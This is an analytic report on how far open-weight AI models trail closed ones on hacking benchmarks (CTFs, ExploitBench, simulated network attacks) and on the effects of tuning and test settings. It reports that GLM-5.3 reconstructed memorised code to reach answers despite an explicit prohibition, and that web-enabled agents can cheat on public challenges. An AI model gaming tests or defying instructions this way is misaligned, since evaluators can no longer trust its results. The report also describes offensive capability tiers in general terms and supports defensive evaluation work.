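AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 23 July, before the model's weights were due. They ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, and found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public, but by late October it had published no narrow-task scores for the model and no newer estimate of the lag.

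The four-to-seven-month estimate therefore applies to open-weight models from April and June 2026. It does not cover GLM-5.3, for which the available estimates come from CAISI and Barry.

Closed models have also improved. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), AISI describes its hardest cyber range so far, a simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

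Open-weight developers may also start to hold back hacking skill, which would make the July lag a poor predictor of future lags. In October 2026, Moonshot AI said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On the company's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The restricted model still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

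## How much tuning and test settings change the open models' scores

AISI and CAISI tested open-weight models as their developers published them. But anyone with the weights can train a model further, so its score in these tests may understate what a determined user could get from it. Several research teams have measured how much this further training, usually called tuning, adds to CTF scores, and the gains range from almost nothing to more than 10 percentage points.

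### Training on CTF attempts

In 2025, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues at Monash University and Amazon wrote two papers on tuning Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models with records of CTF attempts. *Cyber-Zero* used 9,464 simulated attempts, which a language model wrote based on solutions that human players had posted online. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* used only 486 attempts, but these were real runs that had ended in the correct flag.

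The researchers tested the models on the same 323 challenges before and after tuning, and kept those challenges out of the training data. All models ran in one scaffold, EnIGMA+, with up to 40 rounds per attempt. The scores below are success rates for a single attempt.

| Model | Group | InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 86.8% | 18.2% | 30.0% | 39.0% |
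| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 85.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 81.3% | 14.1% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, Cyber-Zero tuning | Open-weight | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, CTF-Dojo tuning | Open-weight | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | Open-weight | 82.5% | 6.2% | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | Open-weight | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

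Cyber-Zero tuning raised the number of challenges Qwen3-32B solved from about 71 to 108. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model six months older than Qwen3, solved 120. Tuning cut the gap between them from 15 percentage points to 3.8, which is about one standard error, so the two models were close to tied.

Cyber-Zero tuning also raised the scores of smaller models, with Qwen3-8B going from 13.3% to 23.2% and Qwen3-14B from 20.1% to 29.1%. The tuned 14B model scored higher than the untuned 32B model, which needs more than twice as much memory.

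Tuning affects the lag less than these gains suggest, because the lag depends on the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V3-0324, a much larger model, scored 30.3% without any tuning, so tuning Qwen3-32B raised the best open-weight score in the table by only 3.1 points, or about 10 challenges. On Cybench, the hardest set, DeepSeek still led the tuned models by 11 tasks to 7. The researchers did not tune DeepSeek.

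Part of the gain may also have little to do with hacking skill. The researchers wrote the simulated attempts in the format of the EnIGMA scaffold, so the models probably learned to operate the scaffold as well as to find flaws. A 7-billion-parameter model that a different team had tuned for software engineering scored zero on all three sets because it failed to follow instructions. After Cyber-Zero tuning, it scored 16.7% overall.

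A change of settings might also have produced some of Qwen3-32B's improvement on Cybench, from 2 tasks to 7, without any training. Shanghai AI Laboratory got the same improvement there by switching on the model's thinking mode, though the two tests used different scaffolds.

CTF-Dojo's training challenges come from the pwn.college archive, which also appears to be the source of CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond. Training on that archive would probably raise a model's score on CAISI's test more than its general hacking skill. There is no evidence that Z.ai or DeepSeek did this.

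Li, W and colleagues (2026) reported in *Feyospace-v1* that, in their own tests, three newer Qwen models gained 13.0, 6.7 and 11.8 points on a pool of CTF challenges.

### What $36 of computing buys

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, by a Princeton-led team, examined how much an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget and without outside help. The open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF challenges set aside for testing, with a single attempt of up to 20 rounds at each. The budget for improving the agent was eight hours on one H100 data-center chip, which cost less than $36.

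The researchers tried five kinds of improvement:

- repeating failed attempts;
- allowing more rounds per attempt;
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure;
- training the model on 33 of its own successful attempts;
- having the model redesign its own scaffold.

Rewriting the instructions worked best, raising the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 58% to at least 81% (0.58 × 1.4). However, the 58% is the chance of solving a challenge in one try, while the 81% counts a challenge as solved if any of up to 15 tries succeeds.

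The study gives little evidence about the gap between open-weight and closed models, because it tested only one model. Customers of closed models can also retry failed attempts and rewrite the instructions. Of the five methods, training most clearly requires the weights. It used 7.1 of the eight hours, which left time for at most three tries per challenge. Training for longer also made the model's attempts more alike, so repeating them helped less.

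### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran the most direct comparison between a tuned open-weight model and a closed one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model on 264 CTF challenges, mostly at high-school or college level, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

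Training slightly raised the score on the professional challenges, but the change was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, the closed model OpenAI had released in April, so even after tuning, gpt-oss was more than three and a half months behind on these tests. The comparison favored gpt-oss, since the researchers tested o3 in its ordinary commercial form.

Other methods helped little. The researchers trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, had it choose the best of several possible next steps, and let it retry. None of these added more than four percentage points. To estimate how far retrying could go, they fitted the formula

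pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α),

where pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts and *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt. The exponent α describes how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, they are fully independent, and a model with a 5% chance per attempt would need 27 attempts to reach 75%. If α is 0.5, because failures tend to share a cause, the same model would need about 730. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the fitted curve gave 367 attempts.

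Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain to gpt-oss's earlier training. The model never refused a task in the cyber tests, so removing refusals added nothing. Most of its failures were general mistakes, such as misusing tools, wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent. This would also explain why Qwen3-32B gained so much more, since tuning on CTFs appears to help most when a model has had little practice at long, multi-step tasks.

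According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the tuned model did not reach "High" cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI considers a model to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI had an interest in this result, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The researchers acknowledge that their training set was small and their scaffold simple, so a better-prepared attacker might do better.

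### GLM-5.3 and the lag on release day

Z.ai got a much larger gain from further training. According to its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training is the work a developer does on a model after it has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitBench.

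Further training can shrink the lag measured on a model's release day. In mid-June, CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind closed models on hacking, level with those from February. In mid-August, it put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, level with closed models from April. If someone could have applied Z.ai's later training to GLM-5.2 on its release day, its lag would have been about two months.

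No outsider could have done that in practice. Z.ai needed about two months, a large collection of training tasks and automated graders, and it has not disclosed the training data. An outsider might also have had a worse starting point. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes GLM-5.3 as a fine-tuned version of GLM-5.2, but Z.ai's statement about a shared base could also mean that it repeated the post-training from an earlier version of the weights.

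The two-month figure is therefore an estimate of what the GLM-5.2 base could achieve with a developer's resources, while the four-month figure was measured on what people could download in June. Most users got the gain only when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

### Token budgets and context length

The settings evaluators choose also affect the gap. A small token budget hurts models most on long tasks, which run out of tokens first. According to AISI, no model completed its simulated network "The Last Ones" with a budget of fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to measure recent models. The newest models keep improving above 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate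 what AI agents can actually do*.

AISI's run with 50 million tokens per task is the only direct evidence on whether the budget changes the lag. In that run, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro remained comparable to the same closed models as at the usual budget. The result may understate the open-weight models' lag, at least behind the newest closed models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 already scored near the maximum on AISI's longest narrow tasks at the usual budget, while a larger budget can still raise weaker models' scores. That would make the gap look smaller than it would on harder tasks.

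Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits long attempts. In the Princeton tests, Qwen2.5-Coder exceeded its limit of 128,000 tokens on an average of 8 of the 200 NYU challenges when the agent had 20 rounds, and on about 32 when it had 30. The scaffold made this worse by not shortening old messages. Today's leading open-weight models have much higher limits, and GLM-5.2 accepts a million tokens. No published CTF test seems to have varied context length for both open-weight and closed models, so its effect on the gap is unknown.

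### Repeated attempts

Extra attempts raise every model's score, but they don't necessarily help a weaker model catch up. In the Cyber-Zero tests, Zhuo and colleagues gave untuned and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B up to five attempts at each challenge. On NYU CTF Bench, a second attempt raised the untuned model's score from 2.0% to 3.0% and the tuned model's from 7.7% to 9.6%. The tuned model stayed ahead no matter how many attempts the models had.

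Some open-weight models cost little per attempt, but this helps only when the attacker can start again from the same point. Someone analyzing a downloaded program can try hundreds of times, while a live login page may lock the account after a few failures. CTF challenges usually allow a fresh start, so a score that counts the best of many attempts overstates what a model could do against a live target.

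### Compressed weights

Many users save memory by running compressed weights, such as the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested. The model's 753 billion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each and half that at 8 bits.

No published test seems to compare CTF scores for full and compressed versions of the same open-weight model. CAISI checked its 8-bit copy only on science and mathematics, and did not check the stronger compression that people use to fit a model onto ordinary computers.

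Besides compression, another way to run a large model on a small machine is to load parts of it from disk as needed. noze describes a program called colibri that does this to run GLM-5.2 with about 25 gigabytes of memory. Loading from disk slows the model down, but speed doesn't normally affect CTF scores because evaluators limit tokens instead of time.

### Scaffolds

Researchers have often developed CTF scaffolds with closed models in mind. In the Cyber-Zero paper, Zhuo and colleagues argue that scaffolds such as EnIGMA work well only with the strongest closed models and don't transfer to open ones. Their results with EnIGMA+, their modified version of EnIGMA, partly contradict this.

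DeepSeek V3-0324 solved 11 of Cybench's 40 tasks in EnIGMA+ and 4 in Shanghai AI Laboratory's simpler scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 12 and 9, respectively, so the gap between the two models was one task in EnIGMA+ and five in the simpler scaffold. The tests also had different limits on messages and answers, and chance could move each score by two or three tasks. Even so, the comparison suggests that a simple scaffold can lower an open-weight model's score more than a closed model's.

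By 2026, Z.ai was running its own models in Claude Code, a programming agent from the closed-model developer Anthropic. According to noze, it did so for the GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 entries on the leaderboard of CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws. Z.ai presumably expected its models to do well with that scaffold. Nobody appears to have compared leading open-weight and closed models on CTFs with a scaffold tuned to each model.

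### Hints and web access

Published solutions can also affect the gap. CTF-Dojo (Zhuo et al.) compared models' results on the training challenges with and without hints from human players' write-ups with the flags removed.

| Model | Group | Without hints | With hints | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 36.2% | 46.4% | 10.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 33.0% | 39.7% | 6.7 points |
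| DeepSeek V3-0324 | Open-weight | 30.4% | 33.9% | 3.5 points |
| Qwen3-Coder | Open-weight | 23.9% | 32.5% | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Open-weight | 17.2% | 24.3% | 7.1 points |

Hints widened the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model from 5.8 points to 12.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more from the hints than DeepSeek did, but Qwen3-Coder gained nearly as much as Claude.

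An agent with web access can find such write-ups during a test. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) added web search to an existing agent and confirmed that agents can cheat on reused public challenges. It proposes testing agents on live competitions, where no solutions exist yet. OpenAI allowed web access in its gpt-oss study but, unlike Shanghai AI Laboratory, blocked the sites that held solutions, and it saw no cheating.

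### How far the gains carry over

Closed models improve with extra effort too. On NYU CTF Bench, switching Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the EnIGMA scaffold to D-CIPHER added 5.5 points, while Cyber-Zero tuning added 8.8 points to Qwen3-32B. Customers can switch scaffolds without access to the weights, and the developer of a closed model can also keep training it. A fair comparison would put the same effort into improving open and closed models, and none of these studies did.

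Tuning by outsiders probably shortens the leading open-weight models' lag on CTFs by less than the Qwen results suggest. Those models already have the agent training that Qwen3-32B seems to have lacked, and OpenAI's well-funded attempt to tune gpt-oss gained very little. GLM-5.3's gain is the main evidence against this, but Z.ai achieved it with its own model and methods. No one seems to have published CTF scores for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro before and after tuning by an outside group.

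It is also unclear whether gains on CTFs help with other kinds of hacking. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out that CTF-Dojo accepts an attempt as training material if it ends in the correct flag, without checking the steps that led to it. A model could therefore learn shortcuts that work only in CTF challenges.

Training on related skills has had mixed results. In the Cyber-Zero tests, a 32-billion-parameter model tuned for software engineering scored 12.7% on the CTF sets, while a Qwen2.5 model of the same size without that tuning scored 23.2%. But when Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 mainly to improve its coding, with some training on finding security flaws, the model's ability to exploit flaws rose more than the company had intended.

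OpenAI tested for this kind of transfer by running gpt-oss on five simulated networks. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored zero on all five, so the test could not show whether the CTF training had helped.

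## Open-weight models on exploit writing and simulated networks

A CTF solver needs only the flag from one prepared target. An attacker on a real network usually has to turn a flaw into a working exploit (a program or input that uses the flaw to gain control) and may then have to move through many machines. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the strongest open-weight models of mid-2026 trailed closed ones by four to five months. Evaluators have also built tests of exploit writing and of moving through networks, which are closer to real attacks, and the lags on those range from zero to seven months or more.

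### How ExploitBench scores an exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) collects 41 flaws that became known in 2024 or later in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. The model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that repaired it, so it does not have to find the flaw, but it must write the exploit with V8's normal defenses switched on. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit against each of these flaws.

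ExploitBench has 16 flags for each flaw, in five tiers:

- **Coverage (2 flags).** The model's code makes V8 run the lines that the patch changed.
- **Triggering (3 flags).** The code causes a crash or similar fault in the vulnerable version but not in the repaired one.
- **Control inside the sandbox (4 flags).** The exploit can read and change memory within V8's sandbox, an area meant to contain the damage from a flaw.
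- **Control outside the sandbox (5 flags).** The exploit reaches the rest of the program's memory.
- **Takeover (2 flags).** The exploit redirects the program to an address it did not know in advance, and then runs the attacker's own code. Running one's own code is called arbitrary code execution.

A program checks every flag. To test for arbitrary code execution, it generates a random name that the exploit must give to the target program's main thread, something ordinary JavaScript cannot do. The exploit must succeed in three rounds, each with new random values, so a memorized answer fails.

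Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts per flaw, of up to 300 turns each, and credited any flag that the model reached in at least one attempt. The table counts the flaws on which each model reached at least one flag in a tier, but the last results column counts only arbitrary code execution.

| Model | Group | Triggering | Inside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox | Code execution | Cost per attempt |
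|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, restricted | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

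Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 trailed all five closed models in the table. The only closed model they beat was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model and not a frontier one, so these results cannot show how many months or years the two models lag.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 differ mostly in the upper tiers. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 flaws to Mythos Preview's 37, but it never ran its own code in this test. It did so on one flaw when the researchers replaced their scaffold with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Mythos Preview's lead extends beyond V8. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and describes the model as a major advance in that skill.

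### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on ExploitBench

CAISI scores ExploitBench as the percentage of available flags that a model captures. If all 16 flags apply to every flaw, a model earns 12.5% just by reaching the code that the patch changed. Nearly every model can do this, because the patch shows where that code is.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. Without the 12.5 points for coverage, GLM-5.2 scored about a third as much as Opus 4.8, compared with about four-fifths on CAISI's CTF set. This suggests that GLM-5.2 trails by longer in exploit writing than in CTF challenges. The length of the exploit-writing lag is unknown because CAISI published no ExploitBench score for Opus 4.6, the model it judged most similar to GLM-5.2 in hacking overall.

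UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench again in their joint July assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and also tested the model on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of flags | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
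| ExploitBench, flaws with code execution (of 41) | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, full completions (of 10) | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3's 32.2% comes to about 5 flags per flaw, which is what a model would earn if it triggered every flaw and went no further. The leading US models averaged about 12.

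GLM-5.2's score rose by 3 points between the two publications, from 21.4% to 24.4%, and the institutes do not explain the change. The first score had a standard error of 0.9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to be the cause. Different settings could explain it. In July, CAISI ran ExploitBench with automatic prompts that push a model to keep working, and Lee and Brumley found that similar prompts can raise or lower scores substantially. The prompts they tested raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8. The 3-point rise is small compared with the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the US models, but it is more than a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

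Kimi K3 scored below the 40.7% that CAISI had measured for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. If the scores are comparable, Kimi K3 was at least about three months behind at this level. Mythos Preview, also from April, achieved code execution on 18 flaws in Lee and Brumley's tests, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Three months is only a lower bound in both cases, so the results could fit the CTF lag or a longer one.

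### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run. Each step depends on earlier ones, so a run that gets stuck at step 11 doesn't test whether the model could have done step 20.

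The network is easier to attack than a well-run real one. It has no defenders or defensive software, the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, and its builders included a path to the end. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one completion of the network that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

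In AISI's July analysis, GLM-5.2 trailed by just under seven months on this range. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trailed by at least seven months. Both lags are longer than on narrow tasks. AISI reports broadly similar results on its other ranges.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. Its lag on the early steps was therefore four months, the same as on narrow tasks.

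In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, independent tester Lebovic (2026) also found DeepSeek V4 Pro weak at this kind of work. The test used ten penetration-testing scenarios, in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw by itself. V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.1 overall but approached the scenarios differently, so the two models together could do more than either alone. An attacker can run several open-weight models on the same target, and measuring the lag one model at a time leaves out this combined ability.

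Kimi K3's single completion of The Last Ones gives a shorter lag. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, and GPT-5.5 was the second. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and AISI later reported three of ten. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten about three months after GPT-5.5's release. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%, so the two models could be equally reliable, in which case the lag is about three months. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot AI released the weights after the assessment, so this lag applies to a model people can download.

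Closed models also improved during those three months. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol led AISI's chart of average progress, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, and AISI noted that its estimate of the frontier can change noticeably with later versions of the same model.

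### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about a month after Kimi K3, and the newer model appears to be much better at writing exploits. Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench in September. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. There were probably ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws.

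The success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%. The 1.5-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points, so the two models were indistinguishable on this test. The true uncertainty is larger, because attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together.

Anthropic also used a private benchmark, Binary Exploitation, on which a model has to take full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, and GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 6%, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on none. Differences this small could be due to chance, since a model with a true success rate of 2% would score zero on 100 tasks about 13% of the time. But the test is useful because Z.ai could not have trained on its tasks, and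 GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview there too.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights two weeks later, so the lag at this level of exploit writing was between four and five months. That is about the same as the lag on CTF-style tasks and close to CAISI's estimate of about four months for GLM-5.3 in hacking overall.

Anthropic has an interest in the comparison. It sells closed models and restricted access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues use GLM-5.3's scores to argue that releasing the model without strong safeguards gives malicious users much more capability.

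The four-to-five-month lag depends on counting Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with more widely available models in its own ExploitBench tests, and GLM-5.3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation in June 2026, so GLM-5.3 was at least two months behind generally available models. Because two months is only a minimum, it does not show whether the lag was shorter or longer than on CTF tests.

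Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But CyberGym, which contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects, mainly tests whether a model can make a program crash. On ExploitBench, a crash is in the second of five tiers, and GPT-5.5's results show that a model can reach that tier and still be far from a working exploit. If Z.ai used the ordinary commercial versions of the American models, their safety filters may also have blocked some attempts.

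### Attacks of many steps

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October 2026 on 13 scenarios modeled on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it completed three of the scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, the model used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, built new connections within the network and coordinated work on several machines.

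Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but did not estimate a lag. The lag was about eight months if GLM-5.3 had reached the same stage as GPT-5.2, and shorter if it matched a later closed model. It could therefore be longer or shorter than the lag on CTF tests.

The Straits Times reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, so the difference between 90% and 23% partly depends on which scenarios Irregular used. Astra also came out after GLM-5.3, so its score shows how far ahead the leading closed models were by autumn, but not when closed models passed GLM-5.3's level.

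Tests published in November made the gap look smaller. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built two simulated company networks. In the first, the model breaks into a corporate network through a public website. In the second, it breaks into one company to reach another's systems. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak completed about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

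Those percentages average the two scenarios, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. In the harder scenario, an attack that crossed from one company to another, the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek 21 (68%). If the two scenarios count equally, the OpenAI model completed about 75% of the objectives in the easier one (2 × 81 − 87), which involved a single company's network, and DeepSeek about 78%. The two models would then be about level on the easier scenario, and the whole gap would come from the harder one. Shanghai AI Laboratory saw a similar pattern in early 2026, when GLM-4.7 matched GPT-5.2 on single machines but fell behind on networks of several machines.

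DeepSeek was also cheaper, at $2 to $3 in tokens per attack, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model. A user could run DeepSeek at least five times for the price of one attack with the OpenAI model.

The Vals AI result suggests a shorter lag than the CTF tests do, because DeepSeek came within 8 points of one of the strongest closed models. Estimating the lag in months would require the scores of older closed models.

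Open-weight models did best in a test published later in November. A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI-based security testing, generated new websites with 14 planted flaws each and ran seven models in its own four-agent system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86% per run, but only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once over three runs. The other closed models did worse.

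Open-weight models showed no lag on this test, but it was too easy to measure one well. The test had 14 flaws, so the gap between first place (93%, or 13 flaws) and third (86%, or 12) was one flaw. The comparison included closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic.

### Why the results disagree

The table sets the lags from these tests against the four to five months on AISI's narrow tasks.

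| Test | Open-weight model | What earns credit | Lag suggested | Compared with the CTF lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Average steps completed | At least 7 months | Longer |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Average steps completed | Just under 7 months | Longer |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | Full completions in 10 attempts | About 3 months | Shorter |
| ExploitBench (UK AISI and CAISI) | Kimi K3 | Flags captured | At least 3 months | Unclear |
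| ExploitBench (Anthropic) | GLM-5.3 | Complete exploits per attempt | 4 to 5 months | Same |
| CyberGym (Z.ai) | GLM-5.3 | Mainly crashes | None | Shorter |
| Irregular's scenarios | GLM-5.3 | Full completion at least once | Up to 8 months | Unclear |
| Vals AI's networks | DeepSeek | Share of objectives | Not measurable | Probably shorter |
| A Security's websites | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 | Share of flaws found | None | Shorter |

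Partial credit explains part of the spread. A long attack succeeds only if every step does, so small differences in skill become large differences in completion rates. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, a model that completes one run in ten would succeed at 93% of steps, because 0.93³² is about 0.1. A model that completes seven runs in ten would succeed at 99%. Counting steps would make these models look nearly equal, even though one completes seven times as many runs. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the same effect probably makes DeepSeek look closer in the Vals AI test than it would if only finished attacks counted.

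The number of attempts also matters. Mythos Preview built an exploit for 18 of 41 flaws (44%) in Lee and Brumley's tests, which counted the best of three attempts, but succeeded in only 13.7% of attempts in Anthropic's. If the model had a 13.7% chance per attempt on every flaw, it would succeed at least once in three attempts on about 36% of them (1 − 0.863³), or 15 flaws. Chance or different settings could explain the remaining gap.

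Irregular's "at least once" rule is generous in the same way, so GLM-5.3 may have completed its three scenarios only occasionally.

Memorized code can also raise scores. In a separate Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the researchers had inserted into open-source programs. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can find the flaw by comparing the two versions. GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out remembered code and used it to reach correct answers even when Irregular explicitly prohibited writing it out.

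It is unclear whether memorization shortens the measured lag, because the 80% figure does not apply to the 13 attack scenarios and Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too. ExploitBench gives every model the patch, so remembering the repaired code should help little, although remembering a published exploit could help a lot. The open-weight models also did well on websites that A Security generated for its test, which they could not have memorized.

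The choice of closed models also has a large effect. Vals AI compared DeepSeek with a restricted OpenAI model, while A Security used commercial models but none from Anthropic. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, as CAISI had done in its GLM-5.2 tests.

The lag is longest on long network attacks, where a model has to keep a plan going and cannot skip a step, and shortest on tests that count crashes, single flaws or partial progress. The CTF lag of four to five months is therefore more likely to understate than overstate the lag on multi-step attacks, although Kimi K3's one completion is evidence against this. GLM-5.3's results suggest that the CTF lag is about right for exploit writing.

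## What the lag implies for the spread of hacking skill

AISI measures the lag partly because it amounts to preparation time. While open-weight models trail, cyber defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before the same skill becomes available without the same safeguards. From its estimate of four to seven months, AISI concluded that defenders have only a short window. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

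1. A closed model acquires a hacking skill before any open-weight model does.
2. Trusted defenders use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses.
3. Some months later, an open-weight model reaches the same level.
4. Users remove whatever safeguards the open-weight model has.
5. Attackers gain a skill that they did not have before.

Hacking tests can show whether closed models reach a given skill level first and how soon open-weight models catch up. The lag's effect on the spread of hacking skill also depends on who companies allow to use their closed models, how quickly people patch software and what attackers use.

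### Whether closed models come first

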